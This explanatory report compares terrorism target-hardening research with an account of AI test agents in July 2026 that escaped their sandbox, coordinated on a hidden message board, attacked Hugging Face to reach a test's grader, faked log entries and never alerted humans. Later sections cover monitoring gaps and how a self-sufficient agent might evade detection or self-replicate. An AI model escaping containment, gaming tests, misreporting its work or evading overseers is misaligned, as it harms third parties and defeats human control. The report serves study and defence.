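An attacker might value a successful attack on a festival at 10, a successful attack on a shopping street at 6, and a failed attack on either at −5. If the chance of success is 80 percent at both, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 for the festival and 3.8 for the street. Barriers that cut the chance of success at the festival to 30 percent reduce its value to −0.5, so the attacker goes to the street. The barriers still reduce harm if fewer people get hurt there than would have been hurt at the festival. If the city also cuts the chance of success on the street to 40 percent, the street's value falls to −0.6 and the attacker gives up.

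An attacker who expects to die may not care about the cost of failure, C. If C is zero, both targets keep a positive value however well the city protects them, unless success becomes impossible. This attacker would still go to the street after the city protected the festival, and would go back to the festival once the city protected both. Hardening can't deter such a person, but it makes the attack much more likely to fail.

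Few attackers make calculations like these, but some do consider security. Marchment, Clemmow and Gill (2025), in *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*, describe two who did. Mark Domingo, whom the FBI arrested in 2019 over a plan to bomb a rally in California, told an undercover agent that security cameras had put him off targeting a Jewish place of worship. Eric Rudolph, who bombed the Olympic park in Atlanta in 1996, wrote that guards stopped searching bags when the crowds grew too large.

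Marchment and colleagues distinguish five kinds of displacement. An attacker can change the place, time, target or method, or a different attacker can take up an opportunity that the first one leaves. Hardening can also have the opposite effect, a "diffusion of benefits", in which attacks decline at unprotected places too, perhaps because attackers do not know exactly where the protection ends.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

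US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before then, hijackers seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide, as Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*.

The best-known before-and-after study of hardening is Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type. Their model predicted the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of all the types, then estimated how much the numbers shifted when a government introduced a new policy. This let them look for displacement as well as deterrence.

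After the detectors arrived, there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and seven more assassinations. The shift may have increased casualties. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, say that terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers found ways around the detectors.

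For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications for evaluations of any policy against terrorism. They found ten that were rigorous enough, then excluded three medical ones. In the remaining studies, airport screening reduced hijackings by an average of 6.3 per period and increased other attacks by 6.8. The pooled average of all the screening results was a fall of about one attack, which could easily be due to chance.

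The pooled figure can't show that the detectors achieved nothing overall, because it is an average across different kinds of attack, not a total, and some of the categories overlap. A kidnapping in which the hostage dies can count both as a hostage incident and as a fatal attack. One study used monthly counts of attacks, while most of the others used quarterly counts. Lum and colleagues warn that their pooled figures are only illustrative. The studies' results are similar partly because the same few researchers wrote several of them, using versions of the same data.

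Averaging may also have hidden a benefit at embassies. Lum and colleagues found no significant effect from fortifying them, but their average includes attacks such as hijackings, which embassy walls were never meant to prevent. According to Sandler, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three after the United States strengthened its embassies in 1976. Fortification didn't protect diplomats once they left the building, however, and Enders and Sandler found some displacement here too, with fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run.

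These counts can't show whether the people who would have hijacked planes were the ones who took up kidnapping, and Dugan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they were. They analyzed the time between 826 hijacking attempts, separating terrorists from people who wanted a ransom, a trip to Cuba or something else. After early 1973, nonterrorists made new attempts at about 37 percent of the rate their model would otherwise have predicted. For terrorists the figure was 53 percent, but with only 123 terrorist hijackings, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of three-quarters to a slight rise.

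Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies deterred nonterrorists but not terrorists, though they acknowledge that the evidence for a difference between the two is weak. If they are right, much of the displacement explanation is doubtful. A nonterrorist who would have hijacked a plane to get to Cuba was unlikely to assassinate a diplomat instead, so the rise in other attacks may have had other causes. Metal detectors may also not fully explain the fall in hijackings, because the United States and Cuba reached an agreement on hijackers at almost the same time.

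The narrower finding that screening reduced hijackings is much better supported. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime prevention measures, lists airport screening as "Promising" for this purpose. According to the database, the studies in the review by Lum and colleagues did not examine measures that airports have introduced since 2001.

### Whether protection makes attacks deadlier

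Some attackers may keep attacking a target after its security increases and use more force to overcome it. Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this with data on attacks against aviation and US diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. They looked at whether more attacks killed or injured someone after security increased, and found that attacks had not become deadlier, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017).

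*Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which uses worldwide data from 1970 to 2016, found that militants used suicide attacks more often, and more successfully, against hard targets. This may seem to contradict the evidence above, but the paper compares different targets, many of them military, rather than the same targets before and after hardening. Armed groups may choose suicide attacks for targets that were always difficult, so the finding does not show that new protection makes attacks worse.

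*A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no sign that the large increase in American security after September 11 had displaced attacks onto US targets abroad. However, according to a summary by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, one study found that attacks on US targets abroad became deadlier after 2001, with fatal attacks rising by 18 percent even when Iraq and Afghanistan were excluded. The study attributes this to American counterterrorism measures, but these included invasions and drone strikes as well as better physical security, and anger at the wars could explain the rise without any displacement.

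Two other studies found little or no displacement. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) examined attacks between 1999 and 2011 around the barrier that Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002. They concluded that the barrier and the security operations around it had reduced attacks and deaths with little if any displacement, but they did not separate the barrier's effect from that of the operations. Safer-Lichtenstein (2017), in *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy*, studied government action against radical environmental and animal rights groups. He found no displacement, and several measures had benefits beyond their intended targets.

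### Can lone attackers switch as easily?

Most of this evidence comes from campaigns by organized groups. A group that can no longer hijack planes may have the money, safe houses and skilled members to kidnap people instead. Someone working alone may have only a car, one weapon and no training, which leaves fewer alternatives. Some lone attackers also care about one particular target and would not switch to another.

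A lone attacker with a knife, however, needs no special skills, can find another crowd within minutes, and doesn't need anyone else to agree to a change of plan. Axel Rudakubana, for example, attacked the Southport dance class a week after his father stopped him from taking a taxi to his old school, though he may already have been considering the class.

The nonterrorist hijackers may be a better guide to lone attackers than the groups are. Many acted alone, including the man known as D. B. Cooper, who parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in 1971. Screening also had its clearest effect on nonterrorist hijackers. But most of them wanted to survive and enjoy the result, so they had more reason to fear failure than an attacker who expects to die.

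*Exploring the Continuum of Lethality*, a study of militant Islamists in Europe, found that lone attackers and groups both prefer targets with little protection and almost entirely avoid very well-protected ones. People acting alone were more likely to select particular victims and less likely to aim for mass casualties. Plotters of all kinds had more ambitious targets early in their planning than later. This fits the idea that protection forces attackers to choose less ambitious targets, but they may also scale down because they run out of time, money or nerve.

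A direct test would follow lone attackers before and after a city protected its crowded places. Marchment and colleagues knew of no systematic review of how well such measures prevent terrorism. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, a review of research from 2006 to 2016, found much support for the general approach but called for stronger study designs.

### Barriers against vehicles

On July 14, 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a 19-ton truck along the seafront in Nice for almost two kilometers and killed 86 people. French courts later convicted two of his friends of terrorist conspiracy, but he drove alone. Five months later, Anis Amri drove a truck into a Christmas market in Berlin. German media reported that it stopped after 70 or 80 meters because its automatic emergency brakes came on. The EU had required such brakes on new heavy trucks to prevent ordinary accidents, and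 they worked without anyone having to know who was driving. The two attacks differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how many lives the brakes saved.

Many European cities then installed steel posts or put out concrete blocks. The number of attacks these prevented is very hard to measure. Vehicle attacks are so rare that a city would probably have gone years without one anyway, and an attacker who chose somewhere else would not appear in its records. Individual cases are more useful for showing how barriers fail. In December 2024 a man drove a rented car into the Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, through a gap left in the barriers for emergency vehicles, and killed six people.

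New Orleans had prepared for this kind of attack too. In 2017 the city installed steel posts on Bourbon Street that slid along tracks so staff could open the street to traffic during the day. Dirt and Mardi Gras beads jammed the tracks. In 2019 a security consultancy, Interfor International, warned that a vehicle attack was a realistic threat and that the posts did not seem to work. The city began replacing them only in November 2024, in time for the Super Bowl the following February.

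The posts were therefore out of service when Shamsud-Din Jabbar arrived in the early hours of January 1, 2025. A separate steel barrier, which staff could raise from the road, was lying flat. The police had parked a car across the end of the street, and Jabbar drove around it on the sidewalk.

After the attack, the city asked a consulting firm to review security in the French Quarter. William Bratton, a former New York police commissioner, led the review, which recommended closing Bourbon Street to vehicles. The maker of the new posts had rated them to withstand a vehicle traveling at only about 10 miles an hour, so even the finished project might not have stopped Jabbar's truck. The city had wanted posts that staff could easily put up and take down every day, which was understandable after the trouble with the old ones.

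Strong, working barriers would probably have saved lives on Bourbon Street, but it is less certain that they would have prevented an attack. Jabbar had visited New Orleans twice to scout the area, he was carrying guns, and he had left two homemade bombs nearby, which did not explode. If Bourbon Street had looked impossible to enter, he might have driven into another crowd or started shooting.

Making attacks fail may also discourage imitators. Dugan and colleagues found that hijacking attempts became more frequent after several successful hijackings close together. They also cite earlier work by Holden, who found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to an average of two more attempts, while failed hijackings had no such effect. Vehicle attackers may also copy each other. According to the FBI, Jabbar looked up the Magdeburg attack hours before his own. A study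 that counted attacks only on the protected street would miss any resulting drop in attacks elsewhere.

### Limits on explosives and guns

Unlike a barrier, which protects one place, a limit on weapons or materials makes attacks harder everywhere. An attacker can still switch methods, but the new method may kill fewer people.

Since February 2021, an EU regulation adopted in 2019 has limited the concentration at which the public can buy certain chemicals used in homemade explosives. Countries may license some exceptions. Shops and online marketplaces must also report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The ban works even against a buyer nobody suspects, but somebody has to follow up the reports, and Norway's security service did not follow up a tip about Breivik's chemical purchase in time.

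The main American program of this kind, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, regulated chemical plants and warehouses instead of shoppers. It required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect their chemicals and checked their staff against the terrorist watch list. Its legal authority lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. Terrorists had hardly ever used chemicals stolen from such sites before the program existed, so a few years without such attacks after it lapsed would not prove that it had been useless.

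The evidence on the European rules is also thin. None of the nine completed jihadist attacks in the EU in 2025 involved a bomb, which is consistent with the controls working. But propaganda had been recommending knives and cars for a decade, so many attackers might have chosen them anyway.

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia banned most semiautomatic rifles and shotguns and bought back about 650,000 guns. In the previous 18 years, the country had had 13 shootings in which at least five victims died. It had no more until 2018. At the old rate, there would have been about 16 in those 22 years, so the lack of such shootings is very unlikely to be due to chance.

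That does not prove that the ban was the cause. New Zealand, where many of the banned guns remained legal, also had no such shooting from 1997 until the Christchurch attack in 2019. New Zealand is much smaller, so fewer shootings were likely there anyway, but the comparison weakens the case that the ban alone made the difference. New Zealand banned most semiautomatic weapons within a month of Christchurch. Attacks on that scale had been so rare there that it could take many decades to tell from the number of attacks whether its ban works.

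A ban also leaves some guns legal. In December 2025 a father and son shot dead 15 people at Bondi Beach with guns the father was licensed to own, and Australia then tightened its laws again. Even so, a ban's likely effect on lone attackers is easier to judge than its effect on the total number of attacks. A lone attacker has no accomplice to supply an illegal gun, and someone who has to use a knife will usually kill fewer people.

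### Britain's law on public premises

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 requires places open to the public to prepare for an attack. People also call it Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Hett's mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for it. The bomber's brother helped prepare that attack, so it was not a lone-actor plot, but the law applies regardless of who the attacker is.

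Premises where 200 to 799 people may be present at once must have procedures for evacuating people, bringing them inside, locking the doors and telling them what is happening. They do not have to install anything. Premises and ticketed events with 800 or more people must also take reasonably practicable steps to make an attack harder or less harmful, such as monitoring the area or controlling who comes in. The government allowed at least two years for preparation, so the duties will not begin before April 2027.

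The government expects the law to cost smaller premises about £330 a year each and larger ones about £5,210. There are roughly 155,000 smaller and 24,000 larger premises, so the total is about £176 million a year. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the law would have to prevent 88 deaths a year for the lives saved alone to cover its cost. Terrorists killed 36 people in Britain in 2017, by far the worst recent year.

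This calculation leaves out the benefits of preventing injuries, economic damage and fear, and of using the same procedures in a fire or an ordinary knife attack. These benefits could be large, but they would have to make up most of the return to justify the cost. The case for the smaller sites is stronger than it looks from the total, because £330 a year is very little for a plan that might help staff lock a door in time.

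The law also doesn't cover some kinds of places where lone attackers have struck. The Southport dance class had about two dozen children, far below the threshold of 200. The law doesn't cover a crowd on an open street either, unless the crowd is part of an event that controls entry. Lowering the threshold would cover many more small businesses and village halls, each with a tiny chance of being attacked.

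### Too many targets to protect

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have made the best-known argument that much spending on protection is wasteful. Stewart told The New York Times that protecting against mass-casualty attacks was largely futile because of the "near infinite number of targets". In a paper on airport security, Stewart and Mueller note that attacks on aviation make up only 0.5 percent of all terrorist attacks, and that fewer than half of those are on airports. Of 53 cases since September 11 in which Muslim extremists planned or imagined attacks in the United States, only two included an airport facility among the targets.

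Van Um and Pisoiu (2015), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, cite an estimate by Mueller and Stewart that the United States spent more than a trillion dollars fighting terrorism between 2001 and 2011. An attacker needs only one weak point, so a defender who wants complete security has to protect everywhere, as Sandler points out.

Security may keep attacks on airports rare, so a low number of attacks is not enough to show that the security is wasteful. Displacement is a stronger argument that it is. If attackers can easily switch targets, protecting one shopping center mostly benefits that shopping center. Even a checkpoint that works leaves the people outside it unprotected. At Istanbul's main airport in 2016, screeners at the entrance turned away three attackers, who came back with rifles. Two got inside during the panic, and the third blew himself up outside as people fled.

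One answer is to protect crowds instead of buildings. Bourbon Street is much more attractive to an attacker on New Year's Eve than on an ordinary weekday morning, and a city can move portable barriers to wherever crowds will gather. This reduces the number of places to protect at any one time, but the city still has to choose them. Slocombe and Monaghan (2025) say there is little evidence that the frameworks used to rank targets can predict which ones terrorists will find most attractive. Crowd size is easy to observe, but ranking places by it would not have identified the Southport dance class as a likely target.

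Limiting the means of attack doesn't require choosing which targets to protect, which makes it attractive where the materials have few everyday uses. Restricting a concentrated chemical that hardly any household needs burdens the public little. Nobody can restrict kitchen knives in the same way, and checks on van rentals would inconvenience millions of people.

A faster response can also save lives without anyone having to predict the target. Breivik shot people on Utøya for more than an hour. In a supermarket in Auckland in September 2021, police shot an IS supporter dead within minutes of the start of his knife attack, and all his victims survived. But officers were already following him, and an unknown attacker would probably have had longer. Trained staff, locked doors and first aid kits can help in the minutes before the police arrive. They are much less useful in a truck attack, where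 most of the killing can happen in under a minute.

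## An incident report: the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Companies that test AI agents also use a form of hardening: they run the agents in an isolated environment that is supposed to keep them away from other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of this environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to. This is the best-documented intrusion of its kind. Hundreds of agents took part and wrote to each other throughout, so the incident shows how well defenders noticed AI agents that were coordinating.

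Two long accounts came out on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own response from the investigation. Information about what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from the second account, OpenAI's technical report.

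### Stuck agents and a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software by using one particular flaw. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, intending each to work alone. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

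Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use did not give it a way in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents on an internal service they all used. Late on July 8, one of them left a note there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

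They soon began to divide up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator. The agents also had rules for reserving shared tools and vetoing each other's plans. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

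About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were seeking the test's solutions. METR found that most focused more on how the test was graded. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the grading software or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but expected the grader to also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

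### Two and a half days or four and a half

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying the intruders spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days.

Both figures are right, because they cover different periods. The reconstructed actions run from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, almost four and a half days. The agents spent July 9 and 10 preparing elsewhere and had not yet reached Hugging Face's internal systems. By noze's daily counts, 4,914 of the actions (28 percent) fell on those two days. According to OpenAI, the agents first got internal data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, a little under two and a half days before the last recorded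 action.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives a third figure, six days, which probably comes from the dates METR focused on, July 7 to 13.

### Who noticed what

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the earlier board, and they let the test continue |
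| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service |
| July 6 | OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the board |
| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that leads to its own agents |
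| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, was the first to detect it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort through security signals from its systems, and that several signals taken together exposed the intrusion. Most of the agents' actions had failed (Fortune, 2026), and failed attempts can also leave traces.

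Detection was not especially fast, since the agents were inside for more than two days over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response to this one may have been delayed.

Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators, and METR does not know why. The attack was therefore already weakening when the company shut out the remaining agents, and nobody knows how much further it would have gone at full strength.

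Hugging Face did all this without knowing who was attacking. It could not say in its disclosure which model the agents ran on, and it considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Detection at the target, like a steel post, works regardless of who the attacker is.

Not knowing the source did make the aftermath harder. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, because records of an attack look much like an attempt to carry one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

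OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. The alert two days later was about the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating that activity, OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

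The same kind of contact mapping could have linked the September 11 hijackers through their shared addresses. Here it worked within a day once the two companies compared their information, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

### Coordination that people saw and did not stop

A group of 1,200 has 719,400 possible pairs. If the authorities had a 5 percent chance of intercepting each link, as in the earlier made-up example, they would be practically certain to intercept something even if only one pair in 1,000 was in touch. The example also assumed that one interception is enough to expose the plot, which was not true in this incident.

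The agents wrote to each other on a service that OpenAI ran, mostly in abbreviated English. OpenAI's staff had seen the earlier message board at least twice, in late May and on June 27. The second time, they traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The people in charge of the July 5 response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They repaired the flaw they had found, and the rebuild wiped the board as a side effect.

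The new board appeared a day after testing resumed. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the old board existed, and thinks this made the model more likely to come up with the idea of building another. The agents had found a new route after OpenAI closed the first, which is called displacement when human attackers do it.

The responders of June 27 should not be judged too harshly. Cheating on tests is common among AI models, and as far as anyone at OpenAI knew, these agents had not broken into another company. A board where they swapped hints may have looked like one more oddity. By July 5 there was less excuse, because responders had found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." As in the Southport case,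 one group of people had information that another group needed.

Reading the messages would also have been hard. The agents sent an average of nearly ten a minute for five days, too many for any person to keep up with, and METR often found them hard to understand without a lot of context. But the fact that the agents were exchanging messages at all was enough to show that something was wrong, because OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

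OpenAI had monitoring software that might have helped, but it had not turned it on for these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so testing them on the same incident makes them look better than they are, much as hindsight did for Hank Asher's search for the hijackers. False alarms matter too. A monitor that wrongly flagged one agent in 100 would produce 200 false alarms in a test with 20,000 agents, and responders who get that many may start to dismiss them, as they did in June.

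### No agent warned a person

A conspiracy of 700 people would very likely include someone who talked. If each of 700 agents had even a 1 percent chance of alerting a human, and the chances were independent, the probability that none would do so would be 0.99^700, or less than one in 1,000.

None of the agents told a human what other agents were doing. METR searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found that between three and six, less than half of 1 percent, considered it. Human bystanders often stay silent too, but in the court cases the FBI reviewed, they acted in somewhat under half of the cases where they had noticed something.

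The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some thought it unethical. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI, a few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. But the agents raised their doubts with each other. One paused before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Another asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset for access, and a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person). The veto may have been principled, but it also prevented a message that might have made someone outside suspicious.

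METR's analysis gives three main reasons for the silence. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to reach a person, though they did not look for one. Still others treated the message board as the proper authority and raised the alarm there.

Loyalty may also have played a part. Many agents helped others to their own disadvantage, and some ran experiments that would be useful to the rest but were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test. People who notice a relative's extremism also hesitate to report someone they feel close to, but these agents had known each other for a few days at most.

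A company would be unwise to rely on such agents to report each other. Having many of them adds little protection, because nearly all were copies of one model reading the same board, so whatever kept one silent probably kept the others silent too. Agents built on a different model might behave differently.

The result is weaker evidence about agents that have been given a way to report. These agents had not been told to look out for misconduct and had nowhere to send a warning, and research on human bystanders suggests that both make a difference. OpenAI could test this fairly cheaply by letting some agents watch others misbehave, giving half of the observers a reporting tool, and counting both the accurate and the false reports.

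The records METR examined were far too long for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR found no case of the model lying but could not rule it out. The count of agents that thought about reporting other agents therefore depends on how accurately the model described them. The finding that no agent warned anyone is more reliable, because a warning that reached a person would probably have come to light in some other way.

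### Gaps in the record, and agents that meant no harm

METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would read their records, and they faked entries in about 7 percent of them. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, though better fakes would have been harder to spot.

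OpenAI set the dates for the review, agreed with METR on its seven questions, and could remove anything from the report that was not already public. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

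The agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure how capable they were at their most dangerous. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. So the incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this. Even if few agents would, that might offer less protection than it seems to, since this message board began with one agent's note.

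It is also unclear how unusual the incident was. Outsiders know about it because the target noticed and both companies published what they found. An undetected intrusion would produce no such reports. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have done so too.

The agents were probably easier to study because they were trying to get a better score. METR found that they often worked around automated security checks but rarely considered hiding from people. They left tens of thousands of readable messages on their developer's servers. Agents trying to do harm, or people using agents to do it, would have good reason to encrypt their messages or send fewer.

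## Would an AI agent acting alone escape defenses that look for coordination?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense and wrote to each other constantly, so they were not self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI agent would keep itself running and pursue its aims without help from people or other agents. A search for its accomplices would find nothing, as it would for a person who plans alone. But the agent would still have to get a computer to run on, a model, a network connection and probably money from somewhere. Its chances of escaping other defenses depend largely on how many suppliers it needs and how closely they pay attention.

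### Why it might escape

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to describe such an agent as an intelligence analyst would an adversary. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). They then filled in analysts' standard profile for hackers, which covers who the adversary is, what it can do, what infrastructure it uses and whom it harms.

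An AI agent acting alone has "no ideology, associates, or communications network to trace". Many human lone attackers are easier to catch because they tell a friend or relative what they intend, but an agent has no family to tell.

Investigators may be able to trace even an AI agent acting alone back to the company that trained its model and whoever set it running. Bollinger and colleagues expect this to get harder as the agent moves to other computers.

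A human plotter who needs help has to find people who share the aim, and any of them may turn out to be an informant. An AI agent can copy itself instead. Copies of one model would start with the same aims, so they might need few messages or none. But nearly all of the agents in the July 2026 intrusion were copies of one model, and they still used messages to divide up the work. Copies can do without coordination only when each can finish its part of the job separately.

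An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware is the hardest kind for outsiders to see. Bollinger and colleagues describe the traces visible from outside as "close to zero".

### What it would still need

Human lone attackers depend on suppliers too, but often only briefly. A man who hires a van deals with the rental company once. An AI agent needs computing power for as long as it runs, so the provider has many more chances to notice something suspicious.

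Running an agent also costs money. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day, at a cost of about $75, or $27,000 a year. A business could easily afford that, but an agent that nobody was funding would have to earn the money, steal it or take over other people's computers.

The paper lists 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, and rates how feasible and how helpful it would be to monitor each one.

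| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users show an AI system defying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copying | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
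| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information about the security of software vendors | Medium | Medium |
| Recognizable habits in how agents set up their infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
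| Activity around the clock or faster than any human could manage | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informed guesses, since Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case to test them on when they published the list in June 2026. The list also covers two quite different problems, an agent that has escaped its developer and an agent that an institution has deployed and no longer really controls.

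Both top-rated traces depend on someone seeing what the system produces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, showed that the first can work by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that users had published. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. The monthly number rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, though part of that rise may come from more people using agents and posting what they did. A self-sufficient agent has no user to post a transcript, so the traces it leaves with suppliers matter more, as do reports from people it deals with, who may not know it is a machine.

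An agent inside an institution, by contrast, looks like an ordinary customer to suppliers because its employer pays for everything. Only the employer is well placed to notice a problem, and several of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that staff check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the more urgent danger because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

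### The companies that run the models

Bollinger and colleagues regard inference providers, companies that run AI models on their own computers and sell access to them, as the best place to look for an escaped agent. A cybersecurity director they interviewed said that a leading model needs at least eight to 16 specialized chips, and that some need 72 or more. An agent using such a model will usually have to send every step of its reasoning to one of a few companies. The director called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

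Someone watching the network from outside can see that a computer is contacting an inference provider, but many harmless programs do the same, so only unusual volume or timing would stand out. The provider can potentially learn far more by reading the requests themselves. But customers can buy access without giving their real names, and some providers let business customers turn off logging of their requests and the responses.

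None of this helps if the agent runs a model locally. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a version of this problem. In the first round, criminals were misusing a model from a company that the government had backed, so officials could put pressure on the company. In the second, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and officials lost that leverage. The exercises were about human criminals, but an escaped agent using a downloaded model would pose the same difficulty.

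Some of the specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed doubted that local agents were much of a threat yet. A software engineer said that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". The engineer thought rising hardware prices would push advanced AI further toward the big providers. Tests published in 2026 make these views less reassuring.

### Tests of self-replication

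An agent that can copy itself to new computers does not depend on any one machine, so researchers have tested whether models can do this. In 2025 they mostly tested the steps separately. In one set of tests, RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each, but RepliBench did not test the whole sequence. Another team got a model to copy itself in 70 percent of attempts, after giving it direct access to the destination computer.

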